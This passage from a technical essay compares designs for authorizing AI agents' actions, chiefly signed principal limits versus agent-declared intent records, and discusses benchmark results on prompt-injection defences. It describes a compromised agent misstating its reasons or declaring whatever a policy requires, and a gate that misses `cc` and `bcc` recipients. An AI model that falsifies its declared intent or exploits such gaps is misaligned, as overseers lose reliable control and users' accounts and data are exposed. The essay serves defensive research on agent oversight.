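|---|---|---|
| Who makes the statement | The principal | The agent |
| What the software compares | The call with the signed scope and limits | The declared action's name with the executed action's name |
| What a valid record shows | The principal's key signed these limits | The agent gave this explanation before acting |

The comparison in Sato's draft does not include the goal. An agent could declare `post_adjustment` with the goal "correct an underpaid repair", charge the wrong account and still get a result of "matched". Sato says that a declaration is not proof and that a compromised agent may misstate its reasons. The record is still useful because an investigator can compare the stated reasons with the agent's other actions. The log entry also comes first, so the agent cannot invent an explanation after seeing the outcome, although it can prepare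 a false one in advance.

The risk grows when permission depends on what the agent declares. Sato's draft lets Cedar policies use the agent's own statements. One of its examples permits a payment if the agent gives "instruction" as its reason, and another permits closing a booking if the agent declares a confidence of at least 0.8. A hijacked agent can declare whatever the rule requires. It can do so without lying, because a model that has mistaken a planted note for a command may describe itself as following an instruction.

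Some fields in the record, such as the number of times the enforcement component has already refused the same action, are safer because that component computes them itself, and a policy can reasonably depend on them. A policy can also let the agent's statements make a check stricter, as when the agent asks for a person to decide, but it should not let them make a check looser.

### Should authorization judge purpose?

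McGuinness's draft, Mission-Bound Authorization, does not evaluate whether an action serves the task, beyond whether it matches the approved permissions. McGuinness says agents that take consequential actions on their own also need a separate layer to check individual actions, but treats verifying an agent's stated reasoning as a further problem outside the scope of both layers.

Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, want the endpoint to check each call against the statement of the intent's limits that comes with it, in case an agent along the way has dropped one of those limits.

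The two positions overlap. Jiang and colleagues ask the endpoint to check limits, not to judge purpose, and McGuinness also wants something to check each consequential action. If every limit can be written as a test, such as whether `disputed` is false, both designs lead to a fixed rule at the endpoint. They differ over limits that remain in words, such as "only small corrections", which an endpoint needs a model or a person to interpret.

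There is a good case for keeping interpretation out of authorization. An accounting service run by another company should be able to predict its own decisions and explain them later. Two services with different models might decide the same call differently, and anyone who can influence the text the models read can influence the decision. However, if the service doesn't interpret, the agent has to make the judgement instead, and the agent has read the same untrusted text and has the most opportunity to go wrong.

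Existing benchmark scores can't settle the dispute, because they mostly measure whether a particular attack worked. *The Same Zero* (2026) shows how little an attack rate may reveal. In its tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, a defence that removes unneeded tools allowed none of 576 attacks, which is consistent with a true attack rate of up to 0.7%. But the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks. The paper's own defence allowed three attacks, and the agent completed 79.7% of its tasks. That defence's gate also had a flaw that a banking score would not expose. It looked for recipients in fields with names such as `recipient`, whereas AgentDojo's email tool uses `recipients`, `cc` and `bcc`.

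A more useful experiment would give several systems the same directive and vary only what happens at the endpoint. One would apply the directive alone, another would add every limit that can be written as a fixed test, and a third would add a model that reads the statement of intent carried with the directive. Before the experiment, the people assigning the tasks would list the outcomes they would reject, so that the researchers could not redefine success afterwards. The tasks would include wrong accounts, leaks through permitted messages and duplicate charges, along with plenty of ordinary work. Attackers would know how the model worked and could write text for it to read.

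If the fixed tests prevented nearly all the rejected outcomes, there would be little reason to have an authorization system interpret purpose. The case for a judge would be strong if many such outcomes got past the tests and the judge caught most of them, even under attack, without blocking much legitimate work. If it caught them only when it wasn't under attack, it would help against an agent's own mistakes but not against prompt injection.
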